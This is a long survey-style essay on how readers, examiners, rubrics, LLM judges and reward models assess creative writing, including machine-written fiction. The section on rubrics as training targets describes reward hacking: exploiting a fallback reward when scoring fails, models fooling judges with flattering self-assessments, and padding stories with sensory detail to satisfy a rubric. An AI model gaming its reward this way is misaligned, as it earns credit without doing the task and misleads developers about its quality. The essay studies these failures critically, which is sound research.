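Training should help with some reading difficulties more than others. Hopkins's poem tells a child who is grieving over falling leaves that she is really mourning for herself. A teacher can point this out to a student who has missed it, and the student can check it against the last line. It is harder to correct a student who feels too much or too little, because someone has to decide how much feeling is right. Richards wanted better teaching of this kind of reading, and he lectured on each batch of comments a week after collecting it, but he doesn't compare his readers' agreement before and after the lectures.

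### Fifty-three readers and five schools of thought

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, later measured disagreement among readers. For *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 readers grade 300 papers by first-year college students of widely varying ability. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives. The researchers wanted to see how people differ when nobody controls the grading, so they didn't try to make the readers agree.

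Ninety-four per cent of the papers received at least seven of the nine possible grades, and none received fewer than five. These counts can exaggerate the disagreement, because with 53 readers a single eccentric is enough to add another grade to a paper's list. The correlations between readers are a better guide. A correlation of 1 means that two readers' grades rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The median here was .31, so one reader's grades typically accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in another's. Readers in each profession agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another.

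Diederich and colleagues attributed more than half of the variation in grades to chance or to the preferences of individual readers. In the rest they found a substantial core of agreement about general merit. They also found five "schools of thought" using factor analysis, a statistical method that here grouped readers whose grades rose and fell on the same papers. Haswell (2014), in *Paul B. Diederich?*, lists the five factors as ideas, mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation), organisation, wording and "flavor" (roughly, the personality of the writing).

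These schools may be less solid than their names suggest. In *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) had already tried a similar analysis on 20 readers and 38 essays. They found considerable general agreement and three weak groups that they thought might be due to chance.

If readers do belong to schools that value different qualities, though, some of their disagreement isn't error. A reader who cares about flavor and a reader who cares about mechanics can both be careful and consistent and still give the same paper an 8 and a 3. More practice won't make their scores agree unless someone tells one of them to mark for something else.

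### How examiners raised agreement

Examining bodies tell their readers how to judge, because they have too many scripts to leave marking to taste. *Reliability of Reading of the College Board English Composition Test, December 1963* (1964) reports that about 80,000 candidates wrote a 20-minute essay for the American College Board that month, and 145 readers marked the essays in the following week. Each candidate's score was the sum of two readings, so the average reader marked about 1,100 essays.

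Many examining bodies now use a routine that starts with a marking scheme. Senior examiners then read some of that year's scripts, agree on a mark for each and write down their reasons. The other markers study these samples, practise on further scripts and compare their marks with the agreed ones. Anyone whose marks differ too much has to practise again or doesn't mark. During the real marking, supervisors mix in scripts whose agreed marks are hidden from the markers, and they stop anyone whose marks have moved too far from the agreed ones.

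AQA, an English examination board, has a typical scheme for the GCSE English Language paper that most of its candidates take at sixteen. One question asks for a description or a story and is worth 40 marks. Sixteen of these are for technical accuracy, which includes spelling, punctuation, grammar and the range of sentences and vocabulary. The other 24 are for content and organisation, in four levels:

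| Marks | What the marker looks for |
|---|---|
| 19–24 | Compelling, convincing communication |
| 13–18 | Consistent, clear communication |
| 7–12 | Some successful communication |
| 1–6 | Simple, limited communication |

Each level also has more detailed descriptions. Those for the top level include an ambitious vocabulary, sustained use of linguistic devices and inventive structure. The word "compelling" gives a new marker little guidance, which is the same weakness as Hume's "elegance". New markers probably learn the standard mostly from the sample scripts, because these show what the senior examiners recently found compelling.

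This routine doesn't get rid of disagreement. In 2018 Ofqual, which regulates examinations in England, estimated how likely candidates were to get the grade that senior examiners' marks would have given them. The estimate was 96 per cent for one mathematics qualification and 52 per cent for one English language and literature qualification.

### Ranking by comparison

Some schools have tried doing without the detailed scheme. In comparative judgement, a method that goes back to work by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in the 1920s, a judge sees two scripts, picks the better one and moves on to another pair. Several judges do this many times. A program then looks for the set of scores that best explains all their picks. In the usual version, the chance that script A beats script B depends only on the gap between their scores, *a* and *b*:

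P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Suppose judges pick A over B three times out of four, so the odds are 3 to 1, and also pick B over C three times out of four. The formula then gives odds of 9 to 1 (3 × 3) that A beats C, even if nobody has compared those two. Judges therefore don't have to read every pair. Sixty stories make 1,770 pairs, but a ranking in which each story appears in 20 comparisons takes only 600.

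A judge's harshness doesn't matter, because even a harsh judge has to pick one of the two scripts. But the formula assumes all the scripts lie on a single scale from worse to better. That assumption fails for a panel drawn from Diederich's flavor and mechanics schools, as it would for the two groups of readers who wanted different endings. Programs can flag judges whose picks don't fit the overall ranking, but they flag perceptive dissenters as well as careless judges.

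Reward models usually rest on the same formula, so their developers make the same assumption about raters. They usually do so without the sample scripts or checks for drift that examiners use.

### Ten poets and 106 students

The Consensual Assessment Technique (CAT), which the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982, takes the opposite approach to the examining bodies. Researchers recruit people with experience in the field and give them neither a rubric nor any training. The judges work alone, usually see the works in random order, and rate the creativity of each relative to the others in the set, not against an outside standard. They don't have to explain their ratings. Because the judges have had no training and have never discussed the task, any agreement must come from the works or from something they already had in common. If they were trained first, it could also come from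 the training.

James Kaufman, John Baer and their colleagues used the method to test whether judges need to be experts. They asked 205 college students to write a very short science-fiction poem, modelled on the haiku, and a story called either "2305" or "Execution", with ten minutes for each. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, compared ten published poets' ratings of the poems with those of 106 college students. Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009), in *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, compared ratings of the stories by ten writers, five of them with MFAs, with those of 106 students.

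| | Poems | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of ten experts | .83 | .92 |
| Reliability of ten students | .58 | .53 |
| Reliability of all 106 students | .94 | .93 |
| Correlation between the experts' average and the students' average | .22 | .71 |

Reliability here means roughly how closely a panel's average scores would match those of another panel of the same kind and size. Kaufman and colleagues give .80 to .90 as the usual range for expert panels.

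The last two rows matter most for anyone collecting ratings of poems. The 106 students produced extremely stable scores that agreed very little with the poets' scores. Adding another thousand students would make the scores even more stable, but probably no closer to the poets'. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that students did better on stories because more people read fiction than poetry.

The experts' figures look far better than the .31 that Diederich and colleagues found, but the two numbers measure different things. Averaging cancels out individual quirks, so reliability rises with the size of the panel even if the judges are no better. For *k* judges whose scores correlate with one another at *r* on average, the reliability of their average is:

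R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

A reliability of .83 for the ten poets implies that two of them would typically correlate at about .33. That is almost the same as for two of Diederich's lawyers, executives and English teachers, and ten of his readers would have had a reliability of about .82. So the poets' combined reliability is high largely because there were ten of them. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since a three-line poem gives a judge much less to go on than an essay. Two of the fiction writers would correlate at about .55, which is clearly better. Two students would correlate at only about .1, for both poems and stories.

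This is decent evidence that experienced readers agree more than inexperienced ones, but it doesn't show that training is the reason. The students rated more than 200 pieces for course credit, and some were presumably bored. People who become writers may also have read differently to begin with.

In a later study, *Furious Activity vs. Understanding*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2013) gave the same stories to 41 people with some relevant experience: working English teachers, trainee English teachers, trainee primary teachers and students who did research on creativity. Their average ratings correlated with the writers' at .89. For random groups of ten from the original 106 students, the average correlation was .56, and for one group it was only .22. So judges don't seem to need an MFA to rate ten-minute stories by college students much as professional writers do. These stories probably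 ranged from hopeless to quite good, which makes agreement easier. A jury choosing among five accomplished novels has a harder job, and the study gives no evidence that trainee teachers could do it.

Fish could accept all of these results, since most writers and English teachers have taken similar classes and read many of the same books.

### What markers learn to ignore

An old objection to examiner training is that it produces agreement by teaching markers to attend to whatever is easy to agree about. For example, two people who only count the words in a story can agree perfectly about it.

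*The Impact of Essay Features on Initial Impressions and Final Assessments* (Gardiner, 2004) describes a criticism of holistic marking, in which markers give each essay a single overall score. Critics say that markers read hastily and settle on a score from their first impression. At 1,100 essays a week, that is plausible. Two markers who both judge by the opening paragraph may agree closely, but both will give a low mark to a story that starts badly and improves.

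In 1966 Diederich published a scale for student essays, based on the factors from his 1961 study. Markers scored eight criteria separately and added up the scores, with ideas and organisation counting double. Flavor, which one group of readers in the study had cared about most, was worth five points out of fifty, the same as handwriting. Haswell reports the complaint of another scholar, Bob Broad, that the 1961 study "set out to simplify and standardize" the judging of writing. Haswell had once made a similar criticism, but after reading Diederich's unpublished papers he thinks it unfair, because Diederich meant the scale as a common vocabulary in which teachers could sort out their differences. Broad's charge fits what others later did with the scale better than it fits the study, whose main finding was how much readers differ when nobody tells them how to judge. Diederich and his co-authors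 did hope, though, that the results would lead to closer agreement.

A marker using the AQA scheme would probably give the flawed machine-written passage about Mara in her grandmother's kitchen close to full marks for technical accuracy. Almost anything a current model writes would score as well, so these 16 of the 40 marks would do little to separate one machine story from another. The passage would also score well on linguistic devices, because nearly every sentence has one. The scheme is reasonable for sixteen-year-olds, many of whom can't yet control a simile, but models produce similes easily. Marking their work this way rewards overuse, the habit an editor would most like to correct, and better-trained markers would reward it more consistently.

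Training can still usefully reduce disagreement that comes from misreading, fatigue or different ideas of what a score of 4 means. But a rise in agreement doesn't show whether markers have stopped making mistakes or stopped noticing flavor. Researchers could test this by giving trained markers stories unlike their practice samples and comparing their scores with those of experienced readers who never saw the scheme. If training had only removed mistakes, the two sets of scores should move closer together. If the markers had learned to reward conflict, for example, they would agree among themselves that a story in the *kishōtenketsu* form was dull, but the outside readers might not.

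### Raters for model writing

Much of this would transfer easily to rating stories written by language models. Showing raters sample stories with agreed scores might have reduced the differences in absolute scores that Singh and colleagues found among their three raters. Giving raters some stories twice without telling them would help developers drop those who are guessing and keep those whose taste is unusual but consistent.

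Richards's most basic finding suggests an even easier check, which is to have raters answer two or three questions about what happens in a story before they score it. This would remove ratings by people who had misread the story without removing anyone for unusual taste.

Narrow questions also tend to bring more agreement than the broad ones juries usually have to answer. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects agreement scores from earlier studies, on scales where 1 is perfect agreement. Two people labelling whether a line of improvised dialogue builds on the previous one reached .74. Five readers rating the suspense of sentences in stories reached .52 to .57, and seven joke writers rating how funny a text was reached .40. The studies used different statistics, so the gaps between these scores are only approximate.

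The number of raters needed depends heavily on who they are. By the formula above, a reliability of .90 requires about eight judges who agree as well as the fiction writers did, about 20 who agree as well as Diederich's readers, or roughly 80 who agree as little as the students. Eight writers may cost less than 80 students, and the students' average would be a poor substitute, at least for poems.

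Short calibration sessions might make it possible to use cheaper raters instead of experts. In *Note on Consensual Assessment Technique in Creativity Research* (2005), Dollinger and Shafran showed five psychologists 16 sample drawings before they rated new ones. According to Kaufman and colleagues, the psychologists' ratings of 20 drawings then correlated with those of five artists at .87 for quality and .90 for overall creativity. But the study had no comparison group of untrained psychologists, so it's unclear how much the samples helped. Drawings may also be easier to rate than stories.

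Studies of machine writing have begun to use parts of these methods. *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025) had two annotators score 100 human and 100 model texts with 12 set questions, and reports strong agreement on both kinds. Two annotators are very few, and nobody rated the texts without the questions for comparison. *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (2025) applies the CAT to compare language models with non-experts as judges of poetry. Since the students' ratings of poems bore so little relation to the poets', a model could easily beat non-experts and still be a poor judge of a poem. Other researchers rely on readers already trained through MFAs.

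No one seems to have run the obvious experiment yet. It would split one pool of readers at random, train half of them on sample stories from current models, and have both halves judge new stories, some written by people and some by models. A panel of experienced writers who had never seen the training material would judge the same stories. The trained and untrained readers would reread the stories a few months later, to check whether the training had only taught readers to like what pleases at first.

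## Do written rubrics work on machine writing?

Training readers takes time, so researchers often give raters a written rubric instead. This should work if good writing meets general criteria. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) tested the approach on machine-written fiction using the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, a checklist of 14 yes-or-no questions.

### Fourteen questions from eight writers

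The name comes from the psychologist Paul Torrance, whose tests of creative thinking include finding unusual uses for objects. Scorers look at how many ideas a person has (fluency), how varied they are (flexibility), how unusual they are (originality) and how detailed they are (elaboration). Chakrabarty and colleagues explained these four dimensions to eight people who wrote or taught fiction, including two professors of creative writing, a screenwriter and three MFA students. Each had 20 minutes to propose up to five ways of measuring each dimension in a story, then revised the proposals after reading a piece of fiction from *The New Yorker*. Three of the researchers sorted the 126 proposed measures into 14 groups and kept the best-worded one from each, using GPT-4 to rephrase it as a question where necessary.

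Five of the tests come under fluency and three under each of the other dimensions. The old headings fit fiction only loosely. Fluency, for example, now covers pacing, the balance of scene and summary, figurative language, coherence and the ending, none of which is a count of ideas. One flexibility test is "Does the story contain turns that are both surprising and appropriate?" For originality, raters judge whether the story avoids clichés and whether its form is new. The elaboration tests cover setting, characters and subtext. A story's score is the number of tests it passes, and the researchers didn't expect a good story to pass all of them.

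For the trial they took 12 stories from *The New Yorker*, by authors including Haruki Murakami and Annie Ernaux. GPT-4 reduced each story to a one-sentence plot, from which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote a story of their own. That made 48 stories. Ten new experts, who were university teachers of writing, literary agents and writers with MFAs, read them in groups of four without knowing who or what had written them. Three experts judged each group and gave a written reason for every answer. These are the percentages of "yes" answers on seven of the tests and on all 14 together, with the experts' agreement:

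| Test | *New Yorker* | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts form a unified whole | 92 | 22 | 33 | 56 | 0.27 |
| Ending feels earned | 92 | 8 | 19 | 33 | 0.48 |
| Turns surprise but fit | 89 | 11 | 19 | 31 | 0.39 |
| No clichés | 92 | 3 | 44 | 19 | 0.40 |
| Original form | 64 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Believable to the senses | 94 | 17 | 42 | 58 | 0.33 |
| Has a subtext | 89 | 3 | 11 | 6 | 0.66 |
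| All 14 tests | 85 | 9 | 28 | 30 | 0.41 |

The magazine's stories passed about 12 tests each, the GPT-4 and Claude stories about four, and the GPT-3.5 stories about one. Experts also ranked the magazine's story first in its group 89 per cent of the time.

The comparison put the models at a disadvantage. They worked from a summary of somebody else's story, and when a draft was too short, the researchers had the model expand it, up to 20 times, until it was nearly as long as the original. One expert complained that the machine stories rarely ended well and kept getting bigger in scope, problems that repeated expansion could easily cause. The trial also included no stories by amateurs, so it can't show whether the models wrote worse than an ordinary person would.

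An average kappa of 0.41 shows moderate agreement. It is higher than the 0.17 that *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* reports as the average across 48 studies of reviewers judging manuscripts. But the experienced readers had trouble agreeing on whether the parts form a unified whole. That test had one of the two lowest kappas, 0.27, and is very close to Beardsley's criterion of unity, the oldest criterion of all.

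They agreed much better on how many tests a story passed, with a correlation of 0.69 between their totals. Some of this agreement may only reflect the large difference between the magazine's stories and the rest. Based on the average pass rates, two experts would also reach 0.69 if each gave every story the average total for its source, plus an independent random error of typically 2.7 tests. A jury choosing among the 12 *New Yorker* stories would want to know how well the experts agreed about those.

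The experts' written reasons show that they didn't take the questions literally. One test is whether the story makes "sophisticated use of idiom or metaphor or literary allusion". The stories that passed tended to use such devices sparingly, and many that failed were full of overwrought ones. In effect, the experts judged whether a story used these devices with restraint, which is a better question than the one they were given.

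Three language models from 2023, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, also applied the 14 tests, but they agreed with the majority of the experts no better than chance. Their average kappas were 0.02, 0.04 and −0.01.

Chakrabarty and colleagues concede that the test reflects a small group's taste for highbrow Western fiction. Asking for a new form could penalise a writer who works inventively within an old one, and asking for closure doesn't suit a writer like Brecht, who deliberately refused it.

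### Newer stories, narrower gaps

The pass rates are now mainly of historical interest. *Fabula* (2026), a study of a writing tool built with professional writers, treats them as a record of late 2023 and notes that newer models write better. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), readers who did not know the source of the stories rated human and machine work nearly the same in quality. Only two of 11 ratings, for authenticity and elaboration, differed significantly, and both favoured the machine stories.

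More specific checks still find weaknesses. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) scored first chapters by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on seven measures taken from narrative theory. Both models were strong on consistency and clarity, but scored below 8 per cent for leaving a mystery unresolved, while a model the researchers had trained for fiction scored 32 per cent. All the models did badly at giving background information only when the scene needed it. The researchers chose the measures themselves and were promoting their own model, so the size of its lead deserves some suspicion. Still, any reader can confirm that a first chapter resolves its own mystery too early.

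### What editors change

Three of the researchers behind the Torrance Test then built a list of faults from writers' edits. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) had eight writers edit 200 machine-written paragraphs and describe each problem in their own words. The researchers merged about 50 descriptions into seven faults. Next, 18 writers with MFA training used this list to edit 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The prompts had told the models to avoid clichés and ornamental language, but the writers still made 8,035 edits, or about eight per paragraph.

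| Fault | Share of edits | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice | 28% | The sky "seemed to hover" becomes "hovered" |
| Poor sentence structure | 20% | A long sentence about a drunk friend becomes several short ones |
| Unnecessary exposition | 18% | An expressway loses its description as "a concrete behemoth" |
| Cliché | 17% | Loneliness settles on a woman "like a heavy blanket" |
| Purple prose | The last three share about 17% | Sobs leave "a residue of weary resilience" |
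| Lack of specific detail | | A doctor's vague disgrace gives way to the injuries he treated |
| Inconsistent tense | | Snowflakes that "began to drift" now "drifted" |

The three models had similar faults in similar proportions, and the writers' scores showed no significant difference in quality between them. The word "unspoken" appeared in about 15 per cent of the machine-written paragraphs.

Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, so we can measure how far they agreed when using the list. On a measure of overlap where 1 is a perfect match, they scored 0.57 for which words needed changing, but only 0.23 when the name of the fault had to match too. For example, two writers marked a phrase describing the numbers on a scale as "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One called it a cliché and the other called it unnecessary exposition, and both were probably right. This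 roughly fits Isenberg's view that critics succeed by pointing to a place in the work, not by classifying it.

The number of edits is harder to interpret, because the writers knew that the paragraphs were machine-written and edited no human-written ones for comparison. A writer who believed that a page of Ernaux came from GPT-4o might also find eight things to fix. A second experiment partly addresses this problem. Twelve of the writers ranked three versions of each of 200 paragraphs without knowing which was which, and never saw a paragraph they had edited themselves. The average rank, where 1 is best, was 2.5 for the original, 2 for a version edited by a language model, and 1.5 for a version edited by another writer. So the edits did improve the paragraphs, at least for readers with the same training as the editors.

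### A reward model trained on edits

An edited paragraph and its original also make a good preference pair. They share most of their words, so it is much clearer why one is better than it is with two unrelated responses. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained a small reward model on 1,000 such pairs and tested it on 4,729 others from five sources. The table gives the percentage of human verdicts that the model matched, where guessing would give 50.

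| Pairs | Reward model | AI-text detector | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text against machine text | 99.8 | 100.0 | 67.7 | 7.5 |
| Stories from the Torrance Test | 80.6 | 72.6 | 85.4 | 56.2 |
| Machine paragraphs and edited versions | 72.6 | 56.5 | 41.4 | 37.8 |
| Award-winning authors against MFA students imitating them | 67.3 | 47.3 | 67.5 | 47.7 |
| Chatbot responses, judged by the public | 51.0 | 48.4 | 59.6 | 55.4 |
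| Overall | 74.3 | 65.0 | 64.3 | 40.9 |

The first row accounts for much of the overall result. An AI-text detector, which doesn't measure quality, scored 100 per cent there because the experts had preferred the human text every time. The reward model's near-perfect score on that row could also come from recognising machine prose. When people had written both texts, the reward model did no better than OpenAI's o3, which had no special training for the task. It also could not predict the public's choices at all, which isn't surprising for a model that had learned from MFA graduates.

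A further test with nine experienced writers is more persuasive. Language models drafted 100 short pieces and produced 20 edited versions of each. The writers gave the version that the reward model scored highest an average rank of 1.58, against 2.09 for a randomly chosen edit and 2.26 for the first draft. Random edits hardly helped, so most of the gain came from using the reward model to choose among them.

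In the same test, when two versions scored within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale, a writer preferred the higher-scoring one only 55 per cent of the time. When the gap was more than three points, the figure was 80 per cent. Differences of a few tenths between models on a leaderboard are therefore little better than chance at predicting which one a writer would prefer.

### Judges that agree with one another

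GPT-4o's 7.5 per cent in the first row means it chose the machine text more than nine times out of ten. Chakrabarty and colleagues also print a verdict in which a language model chose its own paragraph over a passage by Ernaux. The model's reasons, given under headings such as "Emotional Depth" and "Pacing and Flow", would seem plausible on a rubric form.

A judge can be wrong in this way and still be very consistent. For *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas collected stories of about five sentences from 60 people and 60 models. Each story had to include three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Two graduate students with creative writing experience and three LLMs (Claude, Gemini and GPT-4) rated 431 of the stories for creativity and related qualities. The reliability of the LLM judges was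 0.86 to 0.94, compared with 0.62 to 0.90 for the students. But the students gave human stories an average of 3.58 out of 5 for creativity and machine stories 2.33, while the LLM judges gave them 2.41 and 4.26.

Adding more LLM judges to this panel wouldn't bring its scores closer to the students', because these judges made the same errors. Their scores rose with the number of different words in a story and fell when its content was unlike that of other stories written from the same three words. Yet this difference in content was the best predictor of high scores from the students. A person who has read hundreds of stories notices when magical letters keep appearing, but a model that rates each story separately can't. Two graduate students are a very small panel of experts, though, and published writers might have judged differently.

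Newer judges do better on some tests, depending on whose verdicts they have to match. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 2,480 pairs of stories from Reddit, comparing their choices with those of Reddit's users. The best ready-made judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, matched the users' preferences on 73 per cent of the pairs, and reward models trained on about 44,000 similar pairs matched them on 78 per cent. These are decent results, but the reward models learned the taste of Reddit's readers.

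*Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduced a test called WritingPreferenceBench, on which ordinary reward models matched 52.7 per cent of verdicts, barely more than chance. Reward models that wrote out their reasoning first matched 81.8 per cent. Individual models' scores ranged from 18 to 92 per cent depending on the genre. A model that scores 18 per cent chooses the wrong text more than four times out of five, so it must have learned a rule that works backwards in that genre.

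According to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), the human verdicts in WritingPreferenceBench came from 11 professional evaluators who had spent eight hours learning to use the rubric consistently. The benchmark kept a pair only if at least two of three evaluators agreed and the scores differed by at least a point. This filtering suits a clean test, but it removes the close calls that take up most of an editor's day, so the 81.8 per cent probably overstates how well the judges perform.

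Longer fiction is harder to judge. For the Peking University study *Towards A “Novel” Benchmark*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave eight trained readers 500 works of English and Chinese fiction, the English ones between 3,000 and 12,000 words long. The readers scored ten qualities, from grammar to emotional resonance, and their agreement was about 0.74 on a scale like kappa's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of ten LLM judges on overall quality, and its scores correlated with the readers' at 0.47 for English. GPT-4o scored machine-written fiction higher than the readers did, especially its own.

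Automatic judges' scores still differ from readers'. For 15 long stories in *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), an automatic judge's scores correlated with readers' at 0.55 overall and at only 0.38 for style and creativity. The judge's scores were also almost six points higher on average, out of 100. The readers themselves differed from one another by an average of nine points on style and creativity. In the 2026 study where people could hardly separate human from machine stories, the LLM judge's scores differed significantly on all 11 ratings. On some ratings, it gave every machine story the same score, whichever model had written it.

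A judge's taste doesn't simply follow its own writing style, so a preference for similar writing may not explain all this. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested a version of this idea with very short stories, comparing models at different stages of training. Post-training made a model's own stories more predictable but hardly changed how much it favoured predictable stories as a judge. Developers therefore can't assume that fixing a model's style will fix its taste, or the reverse. The researchers also checked first whether each judge could tell a story from a ruined copy of itself. In a pilot, some judges could do this when the prompt used the word "better" but not when it used "creative". Every study that uses an LLM judge could include this check, which takes very little work.

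### When the rubric becomes the target

A flawed rubric does limited harm when it is used to test stories that already exist, but when it is used as a training reward, it changes the stories a model writes. In *Writer-R1* (2026), a language model scores a text on each item of a writing rubric, and a program divides the total by the maximum to get a reward between 0 and 1. If the scoring fails, the program gives a reward of 0.4. In principle, then, a model that would otherwise earn 0.3 could get a higher reward by producing a text the scorer can't process.

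Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task well. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models learned to fool the judge by adding long, favourable assessments of their own work. *MetaRubric* (2026) tracks vacuous credit, its term for points that a response earns without the content to justify them.

A better judge might catch those tricks, but it wouldn't help where a text really does satisfy every item and is still poor. This problem is likely to be worse for fiction. For example, almost every writing teacher recommends sensory detail, but a story can include it and still be poor.

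The Torrance Test asks, "Does the writer make the fictional world believable at the sensory level?" According to the notes for raters, this can involve sight, sound, touch, taste and smell. The prompt for LLM judges also told them to list the details that appeal to each sense before answering, which turns a judgement of believability into something close to an inventory. The three LLM judges' kappas with the experts on this question were 0.00, 0.00 and 0.09.

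The invented passage about Mara at her grandmother's window would do fairly well on an inventory. It has a blue cup to see, a clock to hear and cold tea to feel through the china, but nothing to smell or taste. Suppose a 20-point rubric gives one point for each of the five senses and up to 15 for everything else, and the passage earns 9 of those 15. Its reward is (3 + 9) / 20 = 0.60. A second sample adds "The kitchen smelled of lavender and dust, and the tea tasted of copper," and earns (5 + 9) / 20 = 0.70. A third sample drops the clock and the remarks about quiet, as a good editor might, leaving only two senses. Even if the judge notices that the prose is better and awards an extra point, the reward is only (2 + 10) / 20 = 0.60.

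Training makes the lavender version more probable. After enough rounds, every kitchen will have a smell and every drink a taste, whether the story is about divorce, burglary or the moon landing. The judge will have scored these stories correctly, since they include all five senses.

The developer could add that details must be specific, and the model can then write "bergamot and engine oil". If the rubric also says that details should reveal character, the next version might be "bergamot, the smell of a woman who never apologised". This meets the new item by explaining what the detail means, and the writers who edited machine prose would have cut that explanation as unnecessary exposition. Each addition is reasonable, but by Sibley's argument about the delicate vase, a lifeless paragraph can still meet every item, however many the developer adds.

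The researchers had already lost some of the original meaning when they wrote the test. One professor they consulted wanted settings that add to the atmosphere "without succumbing to pathetic fallacy", which means giving human feelings to things like the weather. The final question left out that condition, which would have ruled out the rain that "went on forgiving the garden".

Developers are trying to repair rubrics automatically. *RubricArmor* (2026) simulates how a model could exploit a rubric and fixes the rubric before training begins, while *MetaRubric* revises the rubric during training in response to what the model writes. These methods should help with requests that have definite requirements, where an empty answer is easy to detect, but somebody still has to notice that a detail like the lavender adds nothing.

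### Faults, comparisons and overall grades

Lists of specific faults work fairly well for editing. Writers agree moderately about where a paragraph goes wrong, and another reader can check the passage and decide whether they are right. But only 8 per cent of the writers' edits added a substantial amount of text. Most replaced or removed something, and a paragraph may still be dull when there is nothing left to remove. Language models editing their own drafts were good at simplifying ornate sentences but mostly failed to supply missing detail.

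How well a fault list works also depends on the writing it was drawn from. Wang and colleagues had LLM judges go through a list of typical faults and merits before scoring plot, character and setting. When they added problems that readers had found in machine fiction, GPT-4o's correlation with readers rose from 0.23 to 0.49 on English machine stories but fell from 0.38 to 0.25 on stories by people. Models will also change, so a list that includes "unspoken" as a fault will eventually be out of date.

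Comparisons work best between versions of the same text. A rater who doubts that a mention of lavender adds anything can read the paragraph with and without it, and doesn't need a theory of sensory detail to see that nothing is lost. This is also why edits make useful training pairs. Choosing between two unrelated stories is harder, and the result depends more on the rater's taste.

Overall grades work better than their vagueness suggests. Experts agreed more about how many Torrance tests a story passed than about which ones. In the Peking University study, GPT-4o matched readers better on plot, character and setting when it gave a score directly than when it first worked through the original list of faults. For English fiction, the correlation was 0.41 with direct scoring and 0.31 with the list. A single grade lets a reader weigh a fault against what the story gains from it, as Sibley thought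 critics must, but it gives a writer almost no help with the next draft. Once developers train on the grades, a model can also learn what pleases those particular graders, so developers need other readers, whose verdicts are never used in training, to check whether the stories have improved.

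## Do experts and ordinary readers prefer different writing?

The reward model trained on MFA graduates' edits couldn't predict which chatbot responses the public would prefer. The graduates and the public had judged different texts, so that test can't settle whether experts and ordinary readers want different things. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had experts and general readers judge the same texts in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*.

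### Imitating fifty authors

The researchers recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American MFA programmes, to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Marilynne Robinson. Three writers imitated each author. For each imitation, a writer received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of another passage by that author. The writer then turned the summary into a passage of up to 450 words in the author's style, and was paid $75 with no time limit. The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all models from 2024.

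They also tried fine-tuning, here meaning further supervised training on one author's books. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors, cut them into short passages and had GPT-4o summarise each one. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to write the passages from the summaries, excluding from the training data the passage that the human writers had to recreate.

Readers saw one human and one machine excerpt, without knowing which was which, and picked the better written. In separate trials, they saw the author's original passage alongside the two excerpts and picked the closer imitation. The 28 writers were the expert readers, but they never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance and collected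 10,920 choices.

| Readers and question | Prompted models: odds ratio | Machine picks | Kappa | Fine-tuned GPT-4o: odds ratio | Machine picks | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Experts, style | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |

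These odds ratios make the preferences look larger than they are, because each one compares the odds of picking the machine excerpt with the odds of picking the human one. If readers pick the machine excerpt 70 times in 100, its odds are 70/30 and the human excerpt's are 30/70, so the ratio is about 5.4. Working backwards from an odds ratio (OR):

share of machine picks = √OR / (1 + √OR)

When the models had only a prompt, experts picked the machine excerpt rather than the human one about 27 per cent of the time (an odds ratio of 0.13), while general readers slightly preferred the machine excerpts. After the models were fine-tuned, both groups preferred the machine excerpts.

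The evidence that the experts changed their minds is weaker for quality than for style. The 95 per cent confidence interval for their 58 per cent on quality runs from about 52 to 63. The interval allows for each reader making many choices, but each fine-tuned model wrote only one excerpt, which competed against three human ones, so the result depends on 30 pieces of machine writing. The two conditions also differed in more than the training, since the prompted excerpts came from three models and covered all 50 authors. Fine-tuned models beat the human writers on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, but general readers supplied 21 of the 24 verdicts on each pair, so that count mostly reflects their taste.

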